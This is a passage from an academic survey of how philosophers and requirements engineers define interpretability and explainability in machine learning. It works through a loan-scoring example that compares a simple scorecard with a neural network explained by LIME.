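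*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) casts doubt on a stronger version of this link. It argues that anyone who explains a decision by giving reasons must be able to answer normative questions about the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. It concludes that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions, and that it would be better to treat the methods' outputs as causal explanations. Otherwise, users may expect too much from them and rely on them too heavily.

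Fleisher can accept most of this. He defines explanations by causal patterns, and the lender owes the justification. LIME may help the loan officer establish that missed payments lowered the estimate, and she can then add that the lender worries about them because many people who miss payments default. The network supplies no reasons. But this only works when someone at the lender has a reason to give. Nobody chose System B's weights individually, so an accurate causal explanation may identify a pattern that no employee could defend.

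### Applying the definitions to Systems A and B

A model is interpretable if someone can understand the model itself, and explainable if someone can understand one of its decisions. Only explainability requires an accompanying method. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recommends sorting kinds of interpretability in this way, by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it, and warns that these two things are easy to confuse. For example, an applicant may only want to know why they were refused, but the best explanation may still draw on the model's inner workings.

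Suppose the lender shows the scorecard to everyone except the applicant. For System B, it gives all four stakeholders a LIME report on the refusal and lets everyone except the applicant rerun the application with altered entries. Read literally, Fleisher's definitions give these results:

| Stakeholder | System A interpretable? | System A explainable? | System B interpretable? | System B explainable? |
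|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | no | no | yes |
| Loan officer | yes | no | no | yes, with practice |
| Applicant | no | no | no | doubtful |
| Auditor | yes | no | no | yes, for single refusals |

The applicant's "doubtful" comes from the report's largest entry, −0.21 for more than one missed payment. They can do little with that number because they can't rerun the network to check whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The letter would help them more if it added that the network returns 0.55 for the same file with one missed payment. The auditor can understand single refusals but mostly wants to know whether the network treats two groups of applicants differently. The definition of "explainable" doesn't cover that question, which concerns more than one decision.

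A model can be both interpretable and explainable to the same person, although the table has no example of this. The FICO contest entry was both for users who could follow its calculation, because it also came with short rules and similar past cases.

The "no" answers for System A are awkward. The loan officer can show in ten seconds exactly why the applicant scored 5, yet System A is not "explainable" to her because no explanation method accompanies it. The lender could change the answer to "yes" by running LIME on the scorecard, but at best LIME would return the weights 2, −3 and 1, which are already on the sheet. With its usual bands, it would return something less precise. It makes little sense that adding a redundant or worse account of a model should make the model explainable.

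Fleisher probably included the method because, as he notes, researchers mostly use "explainability" for post hoc methods. The simplest fix is to let the explanation come from any source, including the model itself. System A would then be explainable to the loan officer, and most interpretable models would be explainable too.

Understanding a model isn't always enough to understand what it did. Suppose the lender publishes the scorecard, and an applicant who remembers missing one payment works out a score of 8 − 3 + 3 = 8 and expects approval. The applicant understands the model but doesn't know why the lender refused them, because they don't know that the input in the lender's file shows two missed payments. Räz counts "Which input led to this prediction?" as a request for a partial explanation, although it isn't a why-question. Here the answer would be the most useful thing the lender could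 provide, because the second missed payment may be a clerk's mistake.

The definition of "interpretable" has the opposite problem, as it doesn't specify how the stakeholder comes to understand the model. If a consultant builds a small decision tree that approximates System B over all applications, and the auditor comes to understand the network well enough by studying the tree, then System B is interpretable for the auditor, thanks to a post hoc method. Rudin would reject that conclusion. To keep the usual contrast between "interpretable" and "explainable", the definition would have to require that the stakeholder understand the model directly, without a surrogate.

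It is also unclear how many decisions a method has to explain before the model counts as explainable. LIME may work well for this applicant and badly for the next, if the network's outputs curve sharply near the second applicant's data. System B would then be explainable to the loan officer for only one of the two applicants. It seems better to call individual decisions explainable, rather than the model, and to report how often a method succeeds.

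Finally, the "yes" answers for System B assume that LIME's reports contain information about causal patterns in the network. Fleisher defends this assumption by comparing LIME's simplifications to the deliberate distortions in scientific models. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that writers who draw this comparison haven't said how to tell a good distortion from a deceptive one. She also finds that leading methods, including those of LIME's type, often fail when this distinction is tested.

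### Understandable now, or after a course?

"Understandable" can mean that a stakeholder can already understand the model or that they could learn to. The choice of meaning hardly matters for System B, because even the developer's training isn't enough to understand it. But for a moderately complicated model, such as the FICO entry with its many thresholds, whether it counts as interpretable depends on which meaning is used. The loan officer might be lost on the first day and comfortable with it after a week.

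If any amount of training is allowed, a lack of technical knowledge hardly ever makes a model uninterpretable, since most people could acquire that knowledge eventually. That would contradict Fleisher's treatment of opacity, in which a model is opaque to people who lack the technical knowledge to understand it. But requiring people to understand a model immediately would be too strict, since an applicant who needs two minutes to read the scorecard shouldn't count as unable to understand it.

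Räz holds that explanations should be graspable in principle, after adequate scientific training or with guidance. This standard suits scientists, whose training is part of their job. But training is too much to expect of a loan applicant because, as Páez points out, users of a model aren't supposed to become experts in it. Guidance is more promising for laypeople. Räz considers giving them a simplified explanation together with an expert who tells them how it departs from the full account and whether the difference matters for their purposes. The expert protects them from being misled by the simplification and from being overloaded by a full list of caveats.

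Räz concedes that this costs much more than sending everyone the same sketch. A hypothetical lender that refuses 6,000 people a year and spends 20 minutes on each would need 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time employee. Many lenders could afford that. A reasonable reading of "understandable" therefore allows for the help and study time that a person in each role can get, perhaps a week's course for the loan officer, and a clear letter and a phone call for the applicant. Interpretability then depends on a lender's staffing as well as its model, because the word is defined by what people can understand.

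### Who decides what is sufficient?

Write $U(s,m)$ for how well stakeholder $s$ can understand model $m$. Fleisher's first definition then amounts to

$$m \text{ is interpretable for } s \iff U(s,m) \ge t$$

where $t$ is the level that counts as sufficient. He doesn't say how high $t$ should be or who should set it.

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) criticise appeals to "sufficient understanding", such as the one in the proposal for the European AI Act. They argue that what people need varies with who they are, which aspect of the system they want to understand, and why. They propose describing understanding in terms of abilities, which they group into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know how to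 intervene, an auditor needs to be able to assess the model, and a developer needs to be able to design a better one.

This suggests that a single scale is a mistake. The loan officer may be better than the developer at explaining a refusal to a customer but unable to redesign the system, so neither has the higher $U$ overall. A more careful definition would call a model interpretable for a person *and a purpose*. System A is interpretable for the loan officer when she wants to answer customers' questions, but not when she wants to know whether it is fair, since, as Leblanc points out, a readable formula doesn't show that.

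The people involved have different purposes, so purpose doesn't entirely settle who sets the threshold. A lender may be satisfied with a letter that stops customers from complaining, while an applicant may want enough detail to complain effectively. A lender that sets the threshold can declare almost any letter sufficient, and if each applicant sets it, someone who will never accept a refusal can reject every letter. An outside body could avoid both problems by choosing a task that the letter must enable people to do. For instance, it might require that typical applicants who have read the letter can pick out which of several altered applications would succeed.

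Páez's later work supports this approach. He treats successful use of a system as evidence of understanding it, and this use includes fixing it, improving it, profiting from it and gaming it. He denies that one benchmark fits all cases. By this standard, an applicant who deliberately overstates their income by exactly 15,000 to reach 8 points understands System A very well.

### Understanding a model and understanding a refusal

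Fleisher's definition of "interpretable" concerns objectual understanding, which is understanding a thing or subject as a whole, but he analyzes only understanding-why. He mentions that philosophers dispute which of the two is more basic and says the dispute doesn't affect his arguments. This is fair where he defends methods like LIME, which explain single decisions, but he doesn't give an account of the kind of understanding that "interpretable" requires.

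A person can understand why a model gives each of its outputs without understanding the model. An applicant can follow any one path through Lipton's large decision tree, and so understand any single decision, but couldn't say how the tree treats missed payments in general. The descriptions of objectual understanding that Páez collects fit this case better. In all of them, someone who understands a system grasps how its parts depend on one another. Most people who can do arithmetic understand System A in this sense, but nobody understands the tree.

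Páez also argues that the two kinds of understanding aren't really separate, because understanding a decision takes some understanding of the model that made it. He describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, without knowing something about the atmosphere. Páez thinks that people who alter a model's inputs and watch its outputs are in a similar position. They can form generalisations, but with "a very weak inductive base", whereas real counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works.

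If he is right, the yeses for System B in the table are too generous, because even the developer knows little about how the network arrives at its estimates. But his demand seems too strong when the aim is to understand a single refusal. A loan officer who has rerun hundreds of applications and can usually predict the effect of one fewer missed payment has the abilities that Fleisher requires. In Woodward's theory, experiments like hers are a good way to find causes. Páez himself says that people begin to understand a system by adjusting a lever or a button and observing the effects.

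His argument is stronger for unfamiliar cases. If the lender opens a branch in a city where incomes are twice as high, few of the new files will resemble the ones the officer has tried, so she has no basis for predicting how the network will treat them. She also cannot tell whether the patterns it learned from past borrowers will hold for the new ones, which is the problem Páez emphasises. With System A, she would at least know exactly what the lender is assuming about the new borrowers. A post hoc method can therefore give someone a real but local understanding of a decision, but the interpretable model has an advantage when circumstances change.

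### Does dependence on the person make interpretability subjective?

Räz thinks definitions that tie explanation to its audience threaten objectivity. Explanations already depend on people to some extent, because they have to be graspable. But if each individual decides what counts as grasping, whether something is an explanation becomes a matter of opinion. In the extreme case, whether an answer is adequate could depend on the mood of the person asking. Räz contrasts this with science, where a community decides what its members can grasp, and no individual can settle the matter alone, though the community may disagree or be wrong.

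Understanding a system takes more than feeling that one understands it. Suppose the lender sends two refused applicants a letter saying that "an advanced system considered many aspects of your situation". One finds this perfectly clear and the other is furious. If understanding were a feeling, System B would be explainable to the contented applicant, and the lender could most easily make the system explainable by writing in a soothing tone.

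Fleisher's account rules this out, because it makes understanding an achievement. The letter contains no information about causal patterns, so the contented applicant has nothing to grasp. They can't say what would have changed the result or what to do before applying again. They are wrong about their own understanding, which is a common mistake. Speith and colleagues cite experiments from 2002 in which people had to produce diagrams explaining everyday objects and systematically overestimated how well they understood them. Räz similarly replies that explanations serve a psychological purpose, but are more than a sense of understanding and must have some basis in fact.

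Fleisher's definition is therefore relative to a person but not subjective. Whether someone can reach a shelf depends on their height, but they can be wrong about whether they can reach it, and anyone can check. Similarly, whether System A is interpretable for this applicant depends on what they know and have seen, and asking them a few questions would show whether they can use it. Unlike reaching a shelf, though, understanding comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

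Because interpretability depends on the stakeholder, a lender can't certify System A as permanently interpretable, since next year's applicants will be different people. It has to name a group, such as adults who can do simple arithmetic and have seen the sheet, and accept that some applicants fall outside it. The scientific consensus that Räz describes is of limited help here, because loan applicants may lack the years of shared training that scientists in a field have.

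## Interpretability as the capacity to interpret an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, avoid the threat to objectivity that worries Räz by arguing that understanding depends on the person but explanation does not. On their theory, System B's output of 0.38 already has an explanation, though one that is very hard to understand. Interpreting means turning such an explanation into one that people understand better, and interpretability is the ability to do so.

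Erasmus and colleagues write mostly about medical AI, where many researchers believe that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, and that doctors can't judge whether to trust a system without an explanation of its outputs. Together, these beliefs imply that the most accurate systems are the hardest to assess for trustworthiness, which Erasmus and colleagues find odd because accuracy is a reason for trust. They reject the belief that accuracy reduces explainability.

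### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers have debated scientific explanation since the late 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues use four of the resulting accounts:

- A *deductive-nomological* explanation is a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is an indispensable law. Magnets attract ferrous metals, someone has brought a magnet close to a steel ball, and so the ball moves.
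- An *inductive-statistical* explanation uses a statistical law to show that an event was likely. Mutations in the BRCA1 gene raise the risk of breast cancer, so the fact that a patient has one helps explain her illness.
- A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces the physical processes that led to an event and the points where they interacted. Noise cancellation works because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, interfere.
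- A *new mechanist* explanation describes the parts and activities that regularly produce something, without gaps. For protein synthesis, these include ribosomes, messenger RNA and the binding of the RNA.

Their main example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others. Its grades matched those of experts on 77% of the test images with four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and on 87% with only two (dense and non-dense). In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

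A deductive-nomological explanation of one classification starts from the numbers that encode the image, the layout of the network's 18 layers and all their weights. Suppose the arithmetic gives 5% for fatty, 15% for scattered, 62% for heterogeneous and 18% for dense. The network assigns the most probable category, so it follows that it classifies this image as heterogeneous. The weights and the rule about the most probable category serve as the laws, and the image supplies the particular facts. For System B, the same kind of argument starts from all the weights and constants and the applicant's file, and ends with 0.38. If the lender's threshold is added as a premise, the conclusion is the refusal.

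The inductive-statistical account explains something different here, namely why the network is usually right, by citing how the researchers trained it and on which images. A causal-mechanical explanation describes the operations of each layer as processes and the signals between units as interactions. A new mechanist explanation describes much the same things, with units and layers as the parts and signalling as the activity. It could include the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the network's architecture unless something about the classification turned out to depend on the hardware.

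### Complexity and the indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues call their central claim the indefeasibility thesis. It holds that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The argument is simplest for deduction. Suppose that a fact $x$ follows from a law $L$ and some observations $E$, and that someone replaces $L$ with more detailed laws $L_1, \dots, L_n$ that together entail it. Then

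$$\text{if } L, E \vdash x \ \text{ and } \ L_1,\dots,L_n \vdash L, \quad \text{then } L_1,\dots,L_n, E \vdash x$$

where $\vdash$ means "entails". A valid argument remains valid however long it gets. The scorecard's explanation of the refusal is one short sum and the network's takes 12,100 multiplications, but both deduce the result. The other accounts work similarly. New statistical facts may change how probable an outcome is, but the inference is still of the same kind, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

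The thesis concerns only added complexity, and other changes can ruin an explanation. In a stock example from philosophy, someone puts a hex on salt before dropping it in water. Mentioning the hex worsens the explanation of why the salt dissolved, but it remains an explanation as long as it includes the fact that all salt dissolves. If it instead claims that only hexed salt dissolves, it fails because that claim is false.

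Complexity does make things harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues adopt the view from recent philosophy that understanding something requires both an explanation of it and something that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. Having an explanation is therefore necessary for understanding but not enough. This view commits them to rejecting pragmatic accounts of explanation, on which whether something counts as an explanation depends partly on its audience.

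If they are right, networks are already explainable, and any trade-off is between accuracy and understandability. They suspect that people who call for explainable AI really want something that clinicians, patients and the public can all understand. For such a mixed audience, simplicity may be the only available proxy for understandability, which favours simple and possibly weaker models. If people instead asked for interpretations suited to each audience, a hospital or a lender could keep a complex model.

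### Does the thesis hold, and do the four accounts fit?

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for all four accounts but objects that they leave out a fifth. On the unificationist account of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides. The breast classifier needs a huge number of weights as premises but yields only classifications of breast tissue. On this account, extra premises that yield no new kinds of conclusion do reduce explainability, so the thesis is false. System B also does badly by this measure, since its 12,301 numbers yield only one lender's estimates.

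In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. They read Kitcher as ranking whole sets of arguments, so an argument from a poorly unified set still explains, but less well. They add that the breast classifier's architecture can sort ordinary images into more than 1,000 categories, which gives the theory of such networks some unity. They defend the thesis by setting a very low standard for explanation. If almost any valid derivation counts, calling a model "explainable" hardly distinguishes it from any other. Both sides agree that asking in what sense AI systems are explainable is better than asking whether they are.

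Páez doubts that the four accounts apply to networks at all. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he calls the claim that networks are already explainable either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, since every output has causes. Erasmus and colleagues reject that reading because they mean explanations that people can state. Páez replies that the claim is then false, because nobody can state a true explanation for an opaque network.

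One of his reasons is that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers. Many settings of the weights would predict about equally well, he argues, so nobody can verify which one produced the output. This seems wrong for System B. The lender runs one particular network, and its developer can read the weights, even though training could have produced other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even say this access sets the study of networks apart from other sciences, since researchers can observe every number exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly.

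Páez has a better argument about laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general, and a network's weights are a list of particular facts about one artefact. The weights do define a function that covers every possible application, and Páez compares models to laws of nature in this respect. But the function describes one lender's program and serves one purpose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, likewise finds no general laws or principles in the record of a network's calculation. The deduction of 0.38 is still sound, but "nomological" is probably the wrong word for it.

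The two causal accounts have a similar problem. Páez points out that units pass numbers to each other, and numbers are not physical processes, so talk of signals is only an analogy. Physical processes occur in the computer's chips, but he doubts that anyone could match them to the steps of the calculation. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* more broadly criticizes most philosophers for applying theories of scientific explanation to these systems and leaving aside their mathematical nature.

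These objections weaken the claim that all four accounts fit the theory of interpretation more than they weaken the theory itself. The theory requires only an explanandum, an explanans and some connection between them. A calculation provides all three if showing how to calculate an output counts as explaining it.

### From a hard explanation to an easier one

Erasmus and colleagues give interpretation the same structure as explanation. The interpretandum is an explanation that someone finds hard to understand. The interpretans is a second explanation, offered as easier to understand, and the process of interpretation shows how the two are related. For System B, the interpretandum could be the deduction of 0.38 from all the weights, and the interpretans LIME's short list of features.

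The easier explanation must be usefully related to the original one. "The computer was in a bad mood" is easier to understand than 12,100 multiplications, but it has no such relation to them. On this theory, interpreting a network means interpreting an explanation that involves the network. An explanation that people already understand, such as the scorecard's 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, also counts as interpretable, because it trivially yields an understandable explanation, namely itself.

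Erasmus and colleagues say their framework needs a theory of what makes explanations understandable before anyone can tell whether an interpretation has succeeded, but they don't offer one.

#### Total and partial

A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, both the explanans (what does the explaining) and the explanandum (what is explained). Suppose an explanation of the breast classifier repeatedly refers to a variable $v$, and a researcher discovers that $v$ stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing $v$ throughout changes both parts, since the explanation now shows why white tissue matters to the classification.

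A partial interpretation changes only some parts of an explanation. Usually it changes the explanans and keeps the explanandum, as when a doctor wants a simpler account of the same classification. It can also change only the steps that connect the two. Erasmus and colleagues mention the proof of the four colour theorem, which relies on a computer for steps that no reader could hold in mind. A shorter proof from the same premises would be a partial interpretation.

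System B allows a shortcut of this kind. If 60 of the 100 units in its first layer output zero for the refused applicant, the developer can skip every multiplication involving those zeros, which leaves 6,100 of the original 12,100 and cuts the work from 34 hours to about 17. The shorter calculation is presumably a little easier to follow, so it may count as an interpretation. But the developer still wouldn't understand the result, so "more understandable" is a weak requirement when the original calculation is this hard to follow.

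#### Local and global

Let $D$ be what the explanation $E$ explains, and $D'$ what $E'$ explains. Then

$$E' \text{ is local relative to } E \iff D' \subseteq D$$

The law of gravitation, together with the planets' masses and distances, explains the force between every pair of planets. Eight planets make 28 pairs. A version of the law restricted to the Earth explains only the forces in the 7 pairs that include the Earth, so this version is local relative to the full explanation.

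Calling an explanation "local" therefore compares it with another explanation. Páez objects that the four accounts explain single events and so can't explain a whole model. Treating the thing to be explained as a set of outputs partly answers this objection, because the set can include every output the model would give.

Erasmus and colleagues also use a network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input, which is the number without its minus sign. Two units are enough for this:

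$$h(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$$

The full explanation consists of this function and the inputs, say −1 and 1, from which it follows that both outputs are 1. Someone who only cares about positive inputs can replace $h$ with the simpler function $f(x) = x$, which explains why the input 1 gives 1 and is correct for every positive input. This new explanation is local relative to the full one because it covers only a subset of the outputs. For −1, which is outside its range, it gives −1 while the network gives 1, so anyone who passes on a local explanation also has to say where it holds.

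The same method works on much larger networks. Suppose the units in System B replace negative sums with zero, as is common. For any one applicant, the developer can delete the units that output zero. The remaining units only add up weighted inputs, so the network reduces to a single sum with 20 weights and a constant. For every application that leaves the same units at zero, this sum gives exactly the score that the network converts into a probability. But changing one figure in the application may switch a unit on or off, which changes the weights. A simple local explanation of a network can therefore be exact, though perhaps only for a very small range of applications.

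#### Approximative and isomorphic

If an exact explanation is too complex or covers too little, a similar one may do. Let $f$ be the function that the network computes and $g$ a simpler function. Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring their similarity by the squared difference, added up over all inputs:

$$\int_X \bigl(f(x) - g(x)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

Take $f(x) = x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and look for the straight line $ax + b$ that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives $\frac{a}{2} + b = \frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{a}{3} + \frac{b}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$, so $a = 1$ and $b = -\frac{1}{6}$. The best line is $x - \frac{1}{6}$, and its error is

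$$\int_0^1 \Bigl(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}\Bigr)^2 dx = \frac{1}{180} \approx 0.0056$$

This is a global approximation, because it covers all the inputs. For someone interested in inputs near 0.9, the tangent to the curve at 0.9 is a good local approximation. Its equation is $y = 1.8x - 0.81$.

| Input | $x^2$ | Best line overall | Tangent at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
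| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

If the input rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the output rises by 0.0925. The tangent predicts a rise of 0.09, and the best overall line predicts only 0.05. Over the whole interval, though, the tangent's error is about 0.118, or 21 times that of the best line. Both slopes correctly describe how much the input matters, the tangent's 1.8 near 0.9 and the best line's 1 over the whole interval. A loan applicant who wants to know the effect of a small change needs the local slope, and an auditor who wants the overall pattern needs the global one.

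Straight lines are usually too rigid to imitate a whole network, so researchers often use decision trees instead. A large enough tree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy, but Erasmus and colleagues report that trees built to imitate useful networks tend to be very large. For example, when approximating the curve $x^2$, a tree that cuts the interval into 5 equal steps, with the best constant output for each, does slightly better than the best line. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the line's takes 45 steps, even with a single input. So a tree loses its main advantage, its small size, as it becomes more accurate.

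In the limiting case, the tree computes the same function as the network, which Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation by isomorphism. The new description isn't simpler, though it may seem so to a reader who is more used to its form. "Drop the minus sign" is an interpretation of this kind for the network with two units. It helps because someone can understand one description without understanding an equivalent one, just as they can understand an English sentence without understanding its translation.

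An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. "Square the input, then take the square root" also gives the absolute value of every number, but the network never squares anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. The typology would be more useful if it included this distinction, since an interpretation that matches only the outputs may mislead someone who plans to repair the network.

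### Where LIME belongs

Erasmus and colleagues classify LIME as local and approximative. It covers a small part of what the full explanation covers, and covers it roughly.

They don't say whether the interpretation is total or partial, and the answer depends on the interpretandum. If the interpretandum explains all of System B's outputs, the interpretation is total, because LIME explains only a few outputs near one applicant and uses different premises. If the interpretandum is the deduction of 0.38 for this applicant, the interpretation looks partial, since LIME seems to explain the same output. But LIME's line may return 0.41 for this applicant, in which case it doesn't yield 0.38.

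This creates a problem for the theory, because the interpretans has to be an explanation and Erasmus and colleagues hold that explanations must be accurate. Páez concludes that surrogates can't qualify, since they are always partly false. One solution is to state the margin of error. Suppose the developer can guarantee that, for applications close to this one, the network's output is always within 0.05 of the line's. Since the line gives 0.41, the network's output must be between 0.36 and 0.46. This is a true explanation of a less precise fact, that the output lies in that range. It also explains the refusal exactly, because every number in the range is below 0.5. LIME itself doesn't provide such a guarantee, and even a high $R^2$ doesn't rule out a large error in this applicant's case.

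### Two related definitions and their verdicts on System B

Tomsett and colleagues also make interpretation start from an explanation, but for them it ends in someone's head. An explanation is the information that a system provides about the cause of and reason for an output, and an interpretation is the understanding that a person gains from it. They define three further terms as matters of degree:

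- *Explainability* is how far a system can clarify the causes of its outputs.
- *Transparency* is how far it provides information about its internal workings and its training data.
- *Interpretability* is how far a person gains, and can make use of, the information in the explanations and the information that transparency provides.

*GFGE* (2026) similarly defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from an event, a model or an account. It adds that interpretation can happen twice, first when an analyst interprets a model's behaviour before writing an explanation, and again when the recipient interprets that explanation.

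Others hold that interpretation comes only before an explanation. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) takes up a proposal in which an explanation is the output of an "interpretation function" applied to evidence. On that view, LIME's −0.21 for missed payments is evidence that means nothing until someone works out how the model uses it, and what they work out is the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues hold the opposite, that people need an explanation before they can interpret anything.

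In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli uses "interpretable" only for explanations, and notes that other writers sometimes apply the word to systems. An explanation is interpretable if the person affected by the decision can understand it, often because it describes the model as if it had beliefs and goals. His clearest example is a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME revealed that the network relied on snow in the background. Zerilli paraphrases this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, which lets anyone see that the reason is a bad one, though he doesn't think that networks literally have beliefs.

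Zerilli uses other terms for models. A model is fathomable if it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, and intelligible if a trained person can at least inspect it piece by piece. It is tractable if it consists of definite, computable operations, which is true of every model. System A is all three, while System B is only tractable. System B is a "mathematical glass box" in which every operation is visible but nobody can understand what the operations do together.

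Suppose the applicant initially gets no information about System B except the refusal, and later receives LIME's report. The three definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | System B is interpretable, because someone could produce an easier explanation | System B is still interpretable, and someone has now interpreted it |
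| Tomsett and colleagues | System B is not interpretable for the applicant, who has no explanation to learn from | System B is as interpretable as the applicant's use of the report allows |
| Zerilli | The applicant has no interpretable explanation | The report is interpretable if the applicant understands it |

If the lender sent the applicant the full list of weights instead, Tomsett and colleagues would call System B more transparent, but no more interpretable for an applicant who can't use the numbers. Zerilli applies "interpretable" to explanations and uses it to mean "already understandable", so he would call the list an uninterpretable explanation. Erasmus and colleagues also apply the word to explanations, but they use it to mean "possible to make more understandable". They would call the list interpretable because someone could convert it into an easier explanation.

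A lender would learn the most about how its applicants are doing by using Tomsett and colleagues' definition. A researcher can use the definition in *What is Interpretability?* to find out whether a better explanation is possible, but a lender could satisfy it without explaining anything to anyone. Zerilli's definition makes it easy to evaluate a particular letter, but the letter can be interpretable and still wrong. Zerilli discusses Rudin's case of a surrogate that cites race although the model never uses it. He grants that the surrogate would be somewhat misleading but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. An applicant who wanted to contest the decision would be better off knowing which features the model actually used.

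### Is there an explanation to interpret?

Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would make little sense if every model were already explainable. Engineers who want to improve interpretability are usually trying to understand a model and its behaviour, rather than to interpret an explanation they already have.

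The point about usage is correct, but Erasmus and colleagues know that they are departing from it. They think researchers often say "explainable" when they mean "understandable", and they want to change that. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) lends them some support, as it traces much of the disagreement over whether networks are explainable to different expectations about the type of explanation. Separate words for "has an explanation" and "has an explanation that people understand" would help in such disagreements. But "explainable" and "interpretable" may not be the right words, because they already have so many other meanings.

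The best reply to the point about engineers is that they do have an explanation, namely the full list of weights and operations. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a paper by computer scientists, says that revealing all the mathematical operations and parameters of a network always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. The difficulty is finding an explanation that is both complete and understandable. *Evaluating Explanations* calls the record of every step from a given input to the output a "straightforward explanation", and notes that every network has one. The paper classes this record as a valid explanation but not a good one, since researchers want something compact, in terms of the concepts that the network has learned. Erasmus and Brunet say something similar about unimpressive explanations.

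The reply works well for researchers who reverse-engineer networks. For the unit that computes "and", the three numbers are the interpretandum, and the phrase "a recent missed payment and a low income" is part of the interpretans.

This definition works less well for LIME. Suppose the lender rents System B from a supplier that keeps the weights secret. The loan officer can still run LIME, which needs only the network's outputs. She doesn't have the weights, and would run LIME the same way if she did. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something that one does to an explanation. Even if the full explanation exists on the supplier's computer and LIME's report is related to it, as they could argue, the officer has done nothing to that explanation. Beisbart and Räz describe her situation more accurately. She is trying to understand how a model behaves, and LIME's report is the first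 explanation she has had.

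## Explainability as a relation between system, audience, aspect and context

Requirements engineers treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality that a system should have in addition to doing its job, like security or ease of use. They define it by the help people get in understanding what happened. For example, a loan officer can give a refused applicant this help even if the officer works with a rented network and never sees its weights. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who demand explainability often leave unclear what they mean. Their long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying systems as explainable, which requires a clear statement of what is demanded.

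### Six variables

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines. They found that definitions of explainability differ over what to explain, who explains it, to whom and in what circumstances. Instead of choosing between the answers, they made each point of difference a variable, and they settled on a definition after a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists:

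$$\text{Explainable}(S,X,A,C) \iff \exists E\,\exists I:\ E \text{, by giving } I \text{, enables } A \text{ to understand } X \text{ in } C$$

Here $S$ is the system, $X$ the aspect of it that needs explaining, $A$ the addressee, $C$ the context, $E$ the explainer and $I$ the information that the explainer gives. A system can therefore be explainable only in some respects or only to some people.

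The table fills in the variables for the refused applicant, and for an auditor who is checking how System B treats people under 30:

| Variable | Applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System $S$ | System B | System B |
| Aspect $X$ | why this application fell short of 0.5 | how the network treats people under 30 |
| Addressee $A$ | someone with no training in lending or machine learning | a statistician from outside the lender |
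| Context $C$ | a letter and a ten-minute phone call | a three-week review at the lender's office |
| Explainer $E$ | the loan officer | the developer |
| Information $I$ | "With one missed payment instead of two, the network returns 0.55" | the network's outputs for last year's applications, with each applicant's age and credit file |

With these values, System B is plausibly explainable to both the applicant and the auditor. If the lender swapped the two entries in the last row, the system would be explainable to neither. The applicant could not use thousands of other people's results, and the auditor could not tell from one altered application how the network treats young applicants.

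### What goes wrong without each variable

If the definition left out the aspect, the lender could answer the applicant's one question and then advertise System B as explainable, even though the applicant still has no idea how it treats a change of job. Chazette and colleagues found papers calling for explanations of a system's reasoning, its parameters, its behaviour, the criteria behind its decisions, its accuracy, or its knowledge about the user. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add the choice and preparation of the training data. An applicant from a town that hardly appears in the lender's records might care more about how the training data was chosen than about any of the system's parameters.

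The audience matters because information that explains a system's behavior to one person may not explain it to another. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, imagine a navigation system that leads a driver off the freeway and straight back on because it has received a radio message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but an average driver would need a symbol marking the accident on the map.

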